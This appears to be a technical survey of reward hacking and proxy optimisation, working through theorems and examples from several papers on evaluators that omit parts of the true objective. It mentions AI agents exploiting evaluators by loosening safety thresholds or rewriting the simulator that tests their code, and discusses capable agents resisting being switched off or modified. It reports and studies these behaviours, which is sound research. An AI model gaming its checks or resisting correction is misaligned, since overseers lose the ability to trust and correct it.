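An evaluator that checks whether an answer is fluent, but not whether it is true, will predictably overrate answers that are fluent but false. Effort put into getting the facts right doesn't raise the score, so an optimiser gains by putting that effort into fluency instead. A test on ordinary answers may not reveal the omission, because people who write fluently often get the facts right too. The omission starts to matter when an optimiser can create new answers and trade accuracy for fluency.

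### What happens to the missing features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world by a list of features, each with a lower bound. The true objective U increases with every feature. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every feature. More of one feature therefore eventually means less of another. The evaluator E increases with some of the features and does not depend on the rest, which are the unmentioned features. The optimiser moves between feasible states, by almost any route, until E is as high as it can be.

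They prove that if this process settles on a state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. If one were still above its bound, lowering it slightly would leave E unchanged and free some resources. Spending those on a mentioned feature would raise E, so the state couldn't have had the highest possible score.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. U is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, partly because community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the four features start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16. If the optimiser first moves all of them to 5, the total rises to 20, the highest possible. But the proxy is still below its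 maximum, so the optimiser keeps lowering diversity and well-being to raise revenue and engagement quality, until the features are at 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

The proof needs E to keep rising with each mentioned feature. If the score stopped rising beyond some level, the optimiser could reach the maximum with resources to spare, and nothing would push the unmentioned features down. But E doesn't need to share any features with U. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the theorem also covers a proxy that people chose only because it was correlated with their goal. If the two compete for resources, maximising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum.

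### Whether minimising them is bad

Neth, a philosopher, uses the theorem as the first premise of an argument against maximising proxies:

1. Maximising the proxy drives every unmentioned feature to its minimum.
2. It is bad for every unmentioned feature to be at its minimum.
3. So maximising the proxy is bad.

The second premise isn't always true. Suppose two features x and y are non-negative and x + y ≤ 5, with U = x + 2y and E = y. Maximising E gives y = 5 and x = 0, so x, which E omits, is at its minimum. Yet U is 10, its highest possible value, because a unit of y adds twice as much to U as a unit of x and both count equally towards the limit of 5.

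Neth's main example uses a different resource constraint. Let x be happiness and y beauty, again with lower bounds of zero, and let U = x + y. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a true value of about 6.64. If the evaluator omits beauty because it is hard to measure, so that E = x, maximising E leads to y = 0 and x = log₂ 19, and the true value falls to about 4.25.

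The table shows two starting points. The third column applies if the optimiser raises x first and does not change y until the resources run out.

| Start (x, y) | True value at the start | True value when resources run out | True value at the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |

Maximising the proxy from (2, 2) is slightly better than doing nothing, but from (3, 3) it is much worse. The damage comes late on both routes. On the first, after reaching (4, 2), the optimiser gives up 2 units of beauty to gain only 0.25 units of happiness. An optimiser that cut beauty first would instead lower the true value from the start.

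#### Compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support the second premise with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For every number u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

must be compact, which for sets of this kind means closed and bounded. The condition ignores the lower bounds. Roughly, anyone who moves far enough in any direction must either run out of resources or see the true value fall below u. They prove that Compactness holds exactly when omissions can be arbitrarily costly: whichever features the proxy omits, and however low a value u one names, a sufficiently low bound on any one of the omitted features guarantees that maximising the proxy ends at u or below.

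In the example with happiness and beauty, Compactness holds. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of 0, maximising happiness would push it there, and the true value would be about −5.7. The recommender example doesn't behave this way, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case of the theorem. Its resource constraint is a sum of squares, so pushing diversity below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them, and the total at the proxy's maximum is 14.1 however low the bounds are.

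Neth finds Compactness too weak because it shows only what would happen if the bounds were low enough. When the starting state is (2, 2) and the bounds are zero, Compactness holds, but maximising the proxy still raises the true value. In another example, Compactness holds and the state that maximises the proxy is also the best feasible state.

Neth also finds Compactness too strong, because it excludes every true objective that has a lower bound. If that bound is u, every state within the resource limit has a true value of at least u, and the set of those states is unbounded. Suppose that true value is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) instead of x + y. This function ranks states in the same order but never drops below zero, so Compactness fails. Yet starting from (3, 3), maximising x still ends in a worse state. Many of the guarantees for best-of-n and its alternatives assume that true values lie between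 0 and 1, and Compactness excludes all such objectives.

The second criticism shows that Compactness is the wrong test for someone who wants to know whether a proxy will leave them worse off than they are now. It isn't an objection to the theorem itself. The theorem is about unlimited losses, so it has to exclude these cases, because nobody can lose an unlimited amount of something that has a minimum.

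#### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires every feasible state with the highest true value to have at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy puts all unmentioned features at their minimum, so it can't reach any of these states. Actual Balance is stronger. It requires that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum in the starting state s₀, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than s₀. Maximising the proxy then leads to a state worse than s₀.

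Minimal Balance holds in the example with happiness and beauty, because the best state has y = 3.32. No state with y = 0 has a true value above 4.25, so Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), where the true value is 6, but not from (2, 2), where it is 4. Neth measures the two kinds of failure separately. The loss compared with the best state is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, from either start. This is also the most value worth giving up to learn the true objective and maximise it instead. The loss compared with the start is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

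Both conditions also require less of U than Compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how U ranks states, so neither requires true value to be quantifiable.

The drawback of this improvement is that Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Someone who doubts that minimising an unmentioned feature is bad will also doubt that every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present, even states with far more of everything else. Neth defends the condition with cases such as a university department that maximises its number of publications. If the significance of each paper falls to the minimum, no number of papers makes up for it. This is persuasive for the significance of research or the truth of medical advice, but many omitted features matter much less. Neth's argument does replace a general worry about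 proxies with a question that people can ask about one feature at a time, namely whether anything could compensate for losing it completely.

Considering one feature at a time can also miss a danger. Suppose a factory has two safety systems, each nearly sufficient alone, and its managers maximise output. A state without one of them may well be better than the present one, so Actual Balance fails for both systems. But to maximise output the managers remove both, which could be disastrous.

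### An agent that keeps some of the true objective

Real agents may not respond to the score alone. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work. The agent gives a measured quality the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is the quality's true importance, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent. An unmeasured quality gets only (1 − λ)w. They prove that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than would be best, but not necessarily the minimum. This is a version of a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about employees who neglect the parts of a job that their employer can't easily measure.

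A small example shows how much λ matters. Suppose two qualities are equally important, but the evaluator measures only one of them, at its true weight. The value of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best division of effort is half and half.

| λ | Share of effort on the unmeasured quality | Loss of true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |
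| 1 | 0% | 29% |

In the model, effort on one quality doesn't improve any other. Wang and Huang note that this is often false, since careful reasoning can make an answer both more coherent and more accurate. Scoring coherence would then protect accuracy to some extent. The same point applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because its proof relies on the optimiser being able to lower one feature without changing the others.

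Wang and Huang also argue that evaluators will cover a shrinking share of what matters as AI agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 qualities to check and a hundred give at least 5,050. An evaluator that checked each tool only separately would cover 18% of the qualities with ten tools and 2% with a hundred. But a count of qualities doesn't show how much the missing ones are worth. They also claim that an evaluator that judges the whole outcome can't help, because it outputs a single number and so covers only one dimension. But a single number can depend on every quality that matters. The true objective U is such a number, and an agent that maximised it would neglect none of those qualities.

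### What the remedies require someone to observe

The simplest remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is to forbid the optimiser to change any feature the proxy leaves out. Then, if the proxy values the features it includes exactly as U does when the others stay fixed, every gain in score is an equal gain in true value. From the two starts in Neth's example, the optimiser would stop at 6 and 6.58. But this remedy requires someone to be able to tell whether features nobody has listed or measured are staying constant.

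A second remedy is to update the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is roughly how much true value another unit of resources would buy if spent on that feature. In the recommender example this equals 1/(2sᵢ), so the features that are lowest have the highest sensitivity. At the start, when the features stand at 2, 2, 6 and 6, revenue and engagement quality belong in the proxy. Once they have risen above 5 and the other two have fallen below 5, diversity and well-being should replace them.

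Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under smoothness and curvature conditions, people who can include J features in the proxy can keep increasing true value by always choosing the J most sensitive ones, until the J + 1 most sensitive features are equally sensitive. They must update the proxy frequently relative to how fast the optimiser changes the world. A variant that puts the most and the least sensitive features into the proxy and holds all the others constant converges to the best feasible state.

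The first of these results also assumes that the optimiser wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from one feature goes to another. Without that assumption, the optimiser could destroy a large amount of a feature the evaluator leaves out for a tiny gain in score. The best worst-case guarantee then comes from switching the optimiser off immediately, which results in no gain or loss.

Neth objects that updating requires people to measure any feature that might enter the proxy, and to know how the true objective responds to each one. In the recommender example, the designers would have to add community well-being to the proxy, but they left it out partly because it was hard to measure. If they could measure every feature and knew how the true objective responds to each, they would hardly need a proxy. The objection is weaker for features that are hard but possible to measure. An annual survey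 might show that well-being had become the most urgent concern, which would be reason enough to drop the old proxy. But the new proxy would need a well-being score that the optimiser could use at every step.

The third remedy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to maximise the best available proxy and stop when things get worse. People need to observe only whether true value is rising or falling. On the route from (3, 3) that raises happiness first, someone who stopped at the first decline would end with a true value of about 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. On a route that cuts beauty first, they would stop with a small loss and no gain.

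It can be hard to tell even whether true value is rising or falling. Neth points out that harm may appear only after a delay, and that true value may fall for reasons unrelated to the optimiser, or rise for such reasons while the optimiser does damage. Stopping at the first decline can also be premature, as in the four-output example of best-of-n, where expected true value fell before it rose. An AI system might also resist being switched off. Still, this remedy requires much less than the other two, and people do sometimes notice that things are getting worse without being able to list what matters. A rule could guarantee stopping in time only if there were a known limit on how far E can be from U.

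### The formal definition of reward hacking

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study where complete optimisation ends. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any improvement in the score, at any stage, could make the true value worse. They compare policies by expected total reward over time. Let E(π) be this total under the reward that the agent receives, and U(π) the total under the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

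E(π) > E(π′) and U(π) < U(π′)

The evaluator's reward function and the true one are unhackable if no change of policy raises the score while lowering the true value. Ties are allowed, so two policies can have equal scores and different true values. Some pairs of reward functions are unhackable for uninteresting reasons, either because they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or because one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same total.

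Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the evaluator rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A higher score means the robot cleaned at least one more rewarded room, and failing to clean the kitchen can at most cancel that gain. If the evaluator rewards only the attic, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the second is worth twice as much. In this example, an omission is safe if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single rewarded room.

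An evaluator that omits only the kitchen is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with probability one half, has an expected score and an expected true value of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a score of 0 and a true value of 1. The evaluator therefore ranks the first policy higher, although the second has the higher true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, two nontrivial reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they are equivalent. This is because a policy's total reward is found by multiplying the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy is expected to take that action there, with later times counting for less, and adding up the results. Each reward function therefore has one direction in the space of these frequencies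 along which the total rises fastest. If the directions for E and U differ at all, some small change of policy raises the total under E while lowering it under U.

With one prompt and three outputs, the frequencies are the probabilities of the outputs. The theorem therefore applies to the evaluator that scored Gans's outputs at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Its scores ranked the outputs correctly but led it to misjudge a coin toss.

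The theorem still applies when we consider only good policies, because it holds for any set that contains some policy together with all small variations on it. Skalse and colleagues show that these sets include the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best achievable, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

### Finite sets of policies

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has another reward function that is unhackable with it and neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They find one by gradually turning the true reward into its opposite. At some point, two policies with different true rewards must become tied for the first time, and the reward function at that point hasn't yet reversed any ranking.

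*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, they always do. A second reward function can then only keep the policies' order, reverse it or make them tie, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively.

If an agent can choose only one of Gans's three outputs and can't randomise, an evaluator that gives 1 to outputs 1 and 2 and 0 to output 3 is an interesting unhackable proxy. It never ranks a worse output above a better one. The agent may still choose output 2 and lose 0.3, so unhackability protects against getting worse but doesn't guarantee the best result. The theorem also shows only that some such proxy exists, so a developer with a learned reward model can't be sure that the model is one.

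### How much a worst-case result implies about one system

A single misranked pair of policies makes two reward functions hackable, however small the error and however unlikely the pair. This definition doesn't measure how often E and U disagree, but the angle between their directions does. For small changes of policy in random directions, the share that E and U rank differently is the angle divided by 180 degrees. The angle is about 26 degrees for the evaluator with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, so it ranks about one change in seven differently from U. The angle for Gans's evaluator is exactly 90 degrees, so it ranks half of them differently. An evaluator at an angle of 1 degree would rank only one in 180 differently, but the definition classes all three as hackable.

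A search also does not choose its changes at random. Gans's evaluator disagrees with U on half of all small changes, yet best-of-n with it raises the true value up to n = 4, because the first few draws mostly replace output 2 with output 1, which both E and U favour. A hackable pair can therefore be useful when the search is limited, but the theorem gives no information about where the limit lies.

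The definition also counts disagreements that no optimiser is likely to encounter. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that could have solved climate change. Solving climate change would score low but have enormous true value, which is enough to make the reward hackable, but a robot learning to wash dishes won't discover how to do that. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and Laidlaw and colleagues reject it as too restrictive and use one based on correlation instead.

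Skalse and colleagues made their condition strict because reinforcement learning is unpredictable, and an agent can suddenly discover behaviour that nobody expected. They wanted a guarantee that would hold whatever route the training took, and a pair of rewards that met the condition would provide one. But almost every pair fails it, so failing is weak evidence of danger. They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". If the agent can use any stochastic policy, their theorem does imply that such rewards are almost certainly hackable, but not that optimising them is unsafe. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

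Guarantees become possible again if we ignore small disagreements. Suppose the evaluator's reward is within δ of the true reward at every step, and the agent effectively looks h steps ahead. Then E(π) and U(π) differ by at most δh for any policy π, so if one policy scores more than δh higher than another under E, it can't score more than δh lower under U.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a similar guarantee for agents that plan with an imperfect model of how the world responds to their actions, where the score is the reward the model predicts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the model's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most 1%, disagreements of more than 1 in total reward are impossible when the agent looks up to 11 steps ahead. Reducing the maximum error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends this horizon to 101 steps, only about nine times as far.

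A developer can also ask for a guarantee about fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that its repaired reward is unhackable on two policies, the one that maximises the repaired reward and a reference policy. The repaired reward may still rank any other pair of policies wrongly, but the guarantee covers the comparison that matters most when a developer decides whether to replace an existing system with a newly trained one. The developer can also check that comparison directly by measuring the true value of both policies on a sample of tasks, provided the measurement includes the features the evaluator left out.

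## How much information a safe evaluator must contain

The obvious way to repair an incomplete evaluator is to put more of the true objective into it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a minimum number of bits that an evaluator must contain to be safe if the agent maximises the score perfectly. They argue that this minimum is impossibly large for a realistic task.

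### Counting bits

Their measure is mutual information. Treat U as uncertain, with a probability for each objective that people might have, and let the evaluator E depend on U in some way. Then

I(U; E) = Σ P(u, e) · log₂[ P(u, e) / (P(u)·P(e)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of a possible objective u and a possible evaluator e. This is the average number of bits by which knowing E reduces the uncertainty about U. If eight objectives are equally likely and E reveals which one is true, the mutual information is 3 bits. A designer who builds E from a message of k bits can't put more than k bits about U into it, whether the message is computer code or a file of human judgements.

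Only information that people didn't already have counts. In Gans's example, suppose everything is known except whether output 3 is worth 0.4 or 0.95, which are equally likely. One bit would be enough to identify its value. If the evaluator gives output 3 a score of 0.64 either way, the mutual information between E and U is zero, even though their correlation is 0.88 if the output is worth 0.4.

However, an evaluator can contain many bits of information about U and still be unsafe. The evaluator E = −U contains all the information about U, but maximising it selects the worst option. Meeting a minimum of this kind is therefore necessary for safety but not sufficient.

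### Two ways of knowing nothing

In the model, a designer fixes E. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. Both E and U depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist.

They compare the agent with two baselines. The first, the contemporary value, is the average true value of the best policy that someone could choose without any information about U or the environment. They call it contemporary because an agent that acts blindly leaves the world roughly as it was. The second, the primordial value, is the best average true value that an agent can achieve if it knows its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to U.

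Their example is a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there. If a superintelligent robot maximises the output of an untrained network that turns camera images into rewards, it will do everything it can to bring about whatever images that network scores highest, and the result may look nothing like the present world. Neither robot has any information about what people want, but only the second is competent enough to do much damage.

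Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when average true value falls below a threshold between the two baselines. They assume a gap between the baselines, which is plausible for the robot on the floor but less so for an agent that already controls dangerous machinery, because random commands could be disastrous.

### The lower bound

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments it might be in. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, v the safety threshold, and q the uninformed level, which is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation to allow for negative values. If the agent's average true value is at least v, then

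I(U; E) ≥ d(v ‖ q) / a

d(v ‖ q) = v·log₂(v/q) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

Here d is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that does so with probability q.

A toy case shows where the formula comes from. Each outcome is safe (value 1) with probability q, independently of the others, and otherwise unsafe (value 0). Each is also attainable with probability a. Most policies are safe, and safe policies lead to safe outcomes, so a policy chosen at random usually leads to a safe outcome. But an agent that maximises an arbitrary score picks an attainable outcome without regard to safety, so its outcome is safe only with probability q.

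Suppose 1/a is a whole number L. We can choose the attainable outcomes by dealing all the outcomes at random into L lists and then drawing one list at random. Each outcome still has probability a of being attainable, so this is the same problem. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome on the attainable list. But the designer has to fix E before knowing which list that is, so the highest-scoring outcome on every list matters.

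If a blind choice from a list would be safe only with probability q, but the top outcome is safe with probability v, then E must contain at least d(v ‖ q) bits about that list. The values on different lists are independent, so the bits add up. The designer could do well on some lists and badly on others, but because d is convex, achieving a given average takes the least information when the probability of safety is the same on every list. The total is therefore at least L·d(v ‖ q).

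Marklund and colleagues compare the evaluator to a contingency plan. Naming one safe outcome isn't enough, because that outcome will probably be unattainable. The plan must list about 1/a safe outcomes before at least one of them is likely to be attainable.

### When the requirement becomes prohibitive

With a safety threshold of 0.5, an uninformed level of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the divergence is ½·log₂(50) + ½·log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. The evaluator therefore needs at least 2.33 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. In the toy case, this is not far from what would be enough. A designer could mark every safe outcome among the first 69 million using about 5.6 million bits, and half the time at least one of the marked outcomes would be attainable.

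The next table gives the minimum for other values, still with a threshold of 0.5.

| Largest attainability | Uninformed level 0.01 | Uninformed level one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | 19 bits |
| One in a million | 0.3 megabytes | 2.4 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes | 2.4 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.3 terabytes | 2.4 terabytes |

Attainability affects the requirement far more than the other quantities do. Making the uninformed level ten billion times lower multiplies the requirement by only eight, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplies it by less than three. Whether a requirement is prohibitive also depends on how people supply the information. A text file of 0.3 megabytes is about as long as a short novel. But a choice between two answers gives at most one bit, so supplying the same amount through choices would take at least 2.3 million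 of them, or 2.3 billion if attainability were one in a billion.

Marklund and colleagues estimate a far larger amount of information for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. Each outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. They suggest that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of these records. The total would be at least a million terabytes, about three trillion times the 0.3 megabytes above.

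Nearly all of that difference comes from the divergence. With a threshold of 0.5, a divergence of one terabyte requires an uninformed level of about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The estimate uses the length of a complete record, but the divergence reflects only the bits needed to find some safe record, as Marklund and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper. If one record in a thousand were safe, finding one would take about ten bits, however long the records were. Safe records may be as rare as the estimate implies, because almost every terabyte-long string is gibberish, but then a short rule against gibberish would supply most of the information. The theorem does not account for such rules, because it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent.

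### Testing the premises

Independence means that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, so two logs that differ in a single timestamp would have unrelated values. Real preferences aren't like this. A sentence such as "blackouts are bad" settles the value of an enormous number of outcomes.

A second theorem therefore allows limited generalisation. It divides the outcomes into known groups, where outcomes in the same group share a true value and the values of different groups are independent. The same bound holds, except that a is now the largest attainability of any group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps in their example. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, which makes a group no easier to reach than one of its members.

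The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the bound is still 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one is attainable, and the bound drops to 3.7 bits.

For an agent that runs software for a power grid, many useful groups are closer to the second case. The group of records without a blackout includes some with a hot summer and some with a cold one. The agent can't choose the weather, but it can probably reach some record in the group in either case. But the group also includes records in which the agent loosened the safety thresholds and was lucky, or rewrote the simulator that tests its code. Marklund and colleagues describe both as ways to exploit such an evaluator.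 The true value therefore varies within the group, so the group has to be divided further. The sizes of a and the bound depend on how finely people would have to divide outcomes before the value was the same throughout each group, and nobody has measured that.

The result depends even more on the premise that only outcomes earn reward. Suppose 90% of policies in the toy case are safe. An evaluator that scored policies directly could give the highest score to one chosen at random, and the agent would be safe 90% of the time even though the evaluator contained no information about U. An evaluator that scores only outcomes cannot do this. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the contrast with objectives that reward actions directly, such as training a system to imitate people. They point out that rewarding outcomes is appealing because a designer can ask for a cure for cancer without knowing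 how to find one.

They also state that their results apply to any objective that the AI industry's current methods produce. This claim is too broad, because a reward model for a chatbot typically scores the answer itself, which is the chatbot's action. We could count the answer as the outcome, but a chatbot can always give whichever answer it chooses, so attainability would be 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. The bound better fits agents rewarded for the results of long projects.

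The agent in the theorem also knows its environment perfectly and maximises E without restraint. Developers usually stop training early or penalise changes, and then deploy a model that no longer learns. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model would behave like a maximiser.

Finally, the designer must fix E in advance. In the toy case, if people could wait until they knew which outcomes were attainable, only one list would matter, and the minimum would drop from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works, for instance by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. That would greatly reduce the information needed in advance, as long as people can judge those outcomes before the agent brings them about.

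### A weak score and a constrained optimiser

Marklund and colleagues also prove a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any number of bits K, however small, there is an evaluator containing at most K bits about U, and some amount of optimisation, with which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise choosing between them could not increase true value.

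The agent starts from an even mixture of those policies and reweights them by exp(E/λ), as in training with a KL penalty, with E now the policy's expected score. For very weak optimisation, the average true value rises in proportion to 1/λ, at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value across the policies. The proof uses the evaluator

E = ηU + noise

where the noise is independent of U and η is small enough to keep the information below K bits. The noise adds nothing to the covariance on average, which leaves η times the variance of the true value. This is positive, so a little optimisation is better than none.

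The gain in true value may be tiny. Suppose one of two policies is worth 1 and the other 0, and nobody knows which is which. With η = 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the evaluator contains about 0.0036 bits of information on U. Always choosing the policy with the higher score raises the average true value only from 0.5 to 0.528, and gentler optimisation raises it less.

The theorem shows only that some weak evaluator helps. The evaluator's covariance with U determines what happens at first, so E = −U does harm at any strength, even though it contains the maximum amount of information. Gans's evaluator has a positive covariance with U, so it helps at first. The theorem supports limiting an optimiser that has a useful score containing little information, but it gives no way to find the right λ without knowing U.

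### Whether the turning point can be located in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know beforehand where optimisation turns harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a "principled limit" on it. They argue that a trained system never fully achieves its training objective, because its data are finite, its design can't represent every possible solution, and training stops before finding the best one. They add that the objective itself never fully captures what the developers want. They cite two papers, one by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and one by Majka and El-Mhamdi, which show that the tail of this discrepancy can determine whether further optimisation helps or harms.

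Maier and colleagues argue that because nobody can express the true objective mathematically, nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy. They add that the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions the evaluator leaves unconstrained. They conclude that the harmful case is a "plausible default" and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance.

Even unlimited optimisation loses little if the discrepancy is small for every option, so a discrepancy doesn't by itself imply serious harm. The cited theorems don't make harm the default either. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak law, true value levels off without falling, even though the discrepancy has a heavier tail than the true objective. This conflicts with Maier and colleagues' claim that avoiding harm requires the discrepancy to have the lighter tail.

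Optimisation can give results worse than the base distribution only if the evaluator's errors depend on the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives an example of this in which a lighter tail offers no protection, so the example doesn't support the idea that tail thickness mainly decides the outcome. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

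A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang of a recommender system that influences its user's tastes gives better support for their worry. The evaluator underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape those tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, score and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest score had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

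Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised, using small simulated environments such as grids and trees. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a second, random one. The downturn occurred in 19.3% of their experiments, which is common enough to worry about but not the usual result. That share depends on how they chose the proxies, and it can't be used to argue that downturns are common or rare in large AI systems.

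"Inexpressible" doesn't imply "unknowable" either. People who can't write down what makes a good answer can still judge a sample of answers, including the highest-scoring ones, and so learn about the discrepancy as far as their samples reach. But they can't safely extrapolate further. Dorner and colleagues showed that small searches can give practically identical results whether accuracy later approaches 100% or zero. This supports the claim better than Maier and colleagues' own argument, because it shows that data from weak optimisation can't locate the turning point under much stronger optimisation unless people also know something that limits how E and U can differ.

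With such knowledge, people can sometimes stop optimising before the downturn. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a stopping rule can avoid the downturn in their setting if there is a known limit on the angle between the directions in which E and U rise fastest. People can also watch for the downturn as it happens, as in the "chill optimization" that Neth discusses.

Maier and colleagues argue against waiting and watching, on the grounds that a capable agent has reason to avoid correction whatever its goal is, because being switched off or modified would usually prevent it from achieving that goal. By the time people noticed the harm, they might no longer be able to stop it. If so, a limit set in advance is worth some lost performance. But this argument depends on how such agents behave, which the theorems about error tails don't address. Maier and colleagues also cite philosophers who doubt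 that the tendency to avoid correction is inevitable.

Neither paper seems to have received a published reply. In a forum post also titled *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier and Maier summarise their conclusion more modestly, as a case for being "very cautious" about pushing optimisation too far. The evidence supports this caution better than it supports a specific limit. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent. But nobody can tell whether a margin is wide enough if they don't know where the harm begins.

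## How trained AI systems exploit their evaluators

Researchers can see where optimisation starts to do harm by choosing the true objective themselves. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 with models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model instead of people to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They could then optimise a smaller model's score (the evaluator E) and observe the effect on the gold model's score (the true objective U).

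### The rise and fall of the gold reward

The gold reward rose at first and later fell, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the untuned model, and set that model's gold reward to zero. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model and its training data. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the evaluator's errors reduce that gain. The second formula implies an infinitely steep rise at very small d, so it can't be right there.

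Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain is gone at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone when the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If best-of-n peaked at n = 100, it would take about 5 million draws to lose the whole gain. With Gans's three outputs, the gain disappears after far fewer draws, peaking at n = 4 and reaching zero by n = 19.

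Gao and colleagues based the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold reward well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so it didn't exploit the evaluator's errors more than a smaller one did. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating this result, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate an evaluator deliberately.

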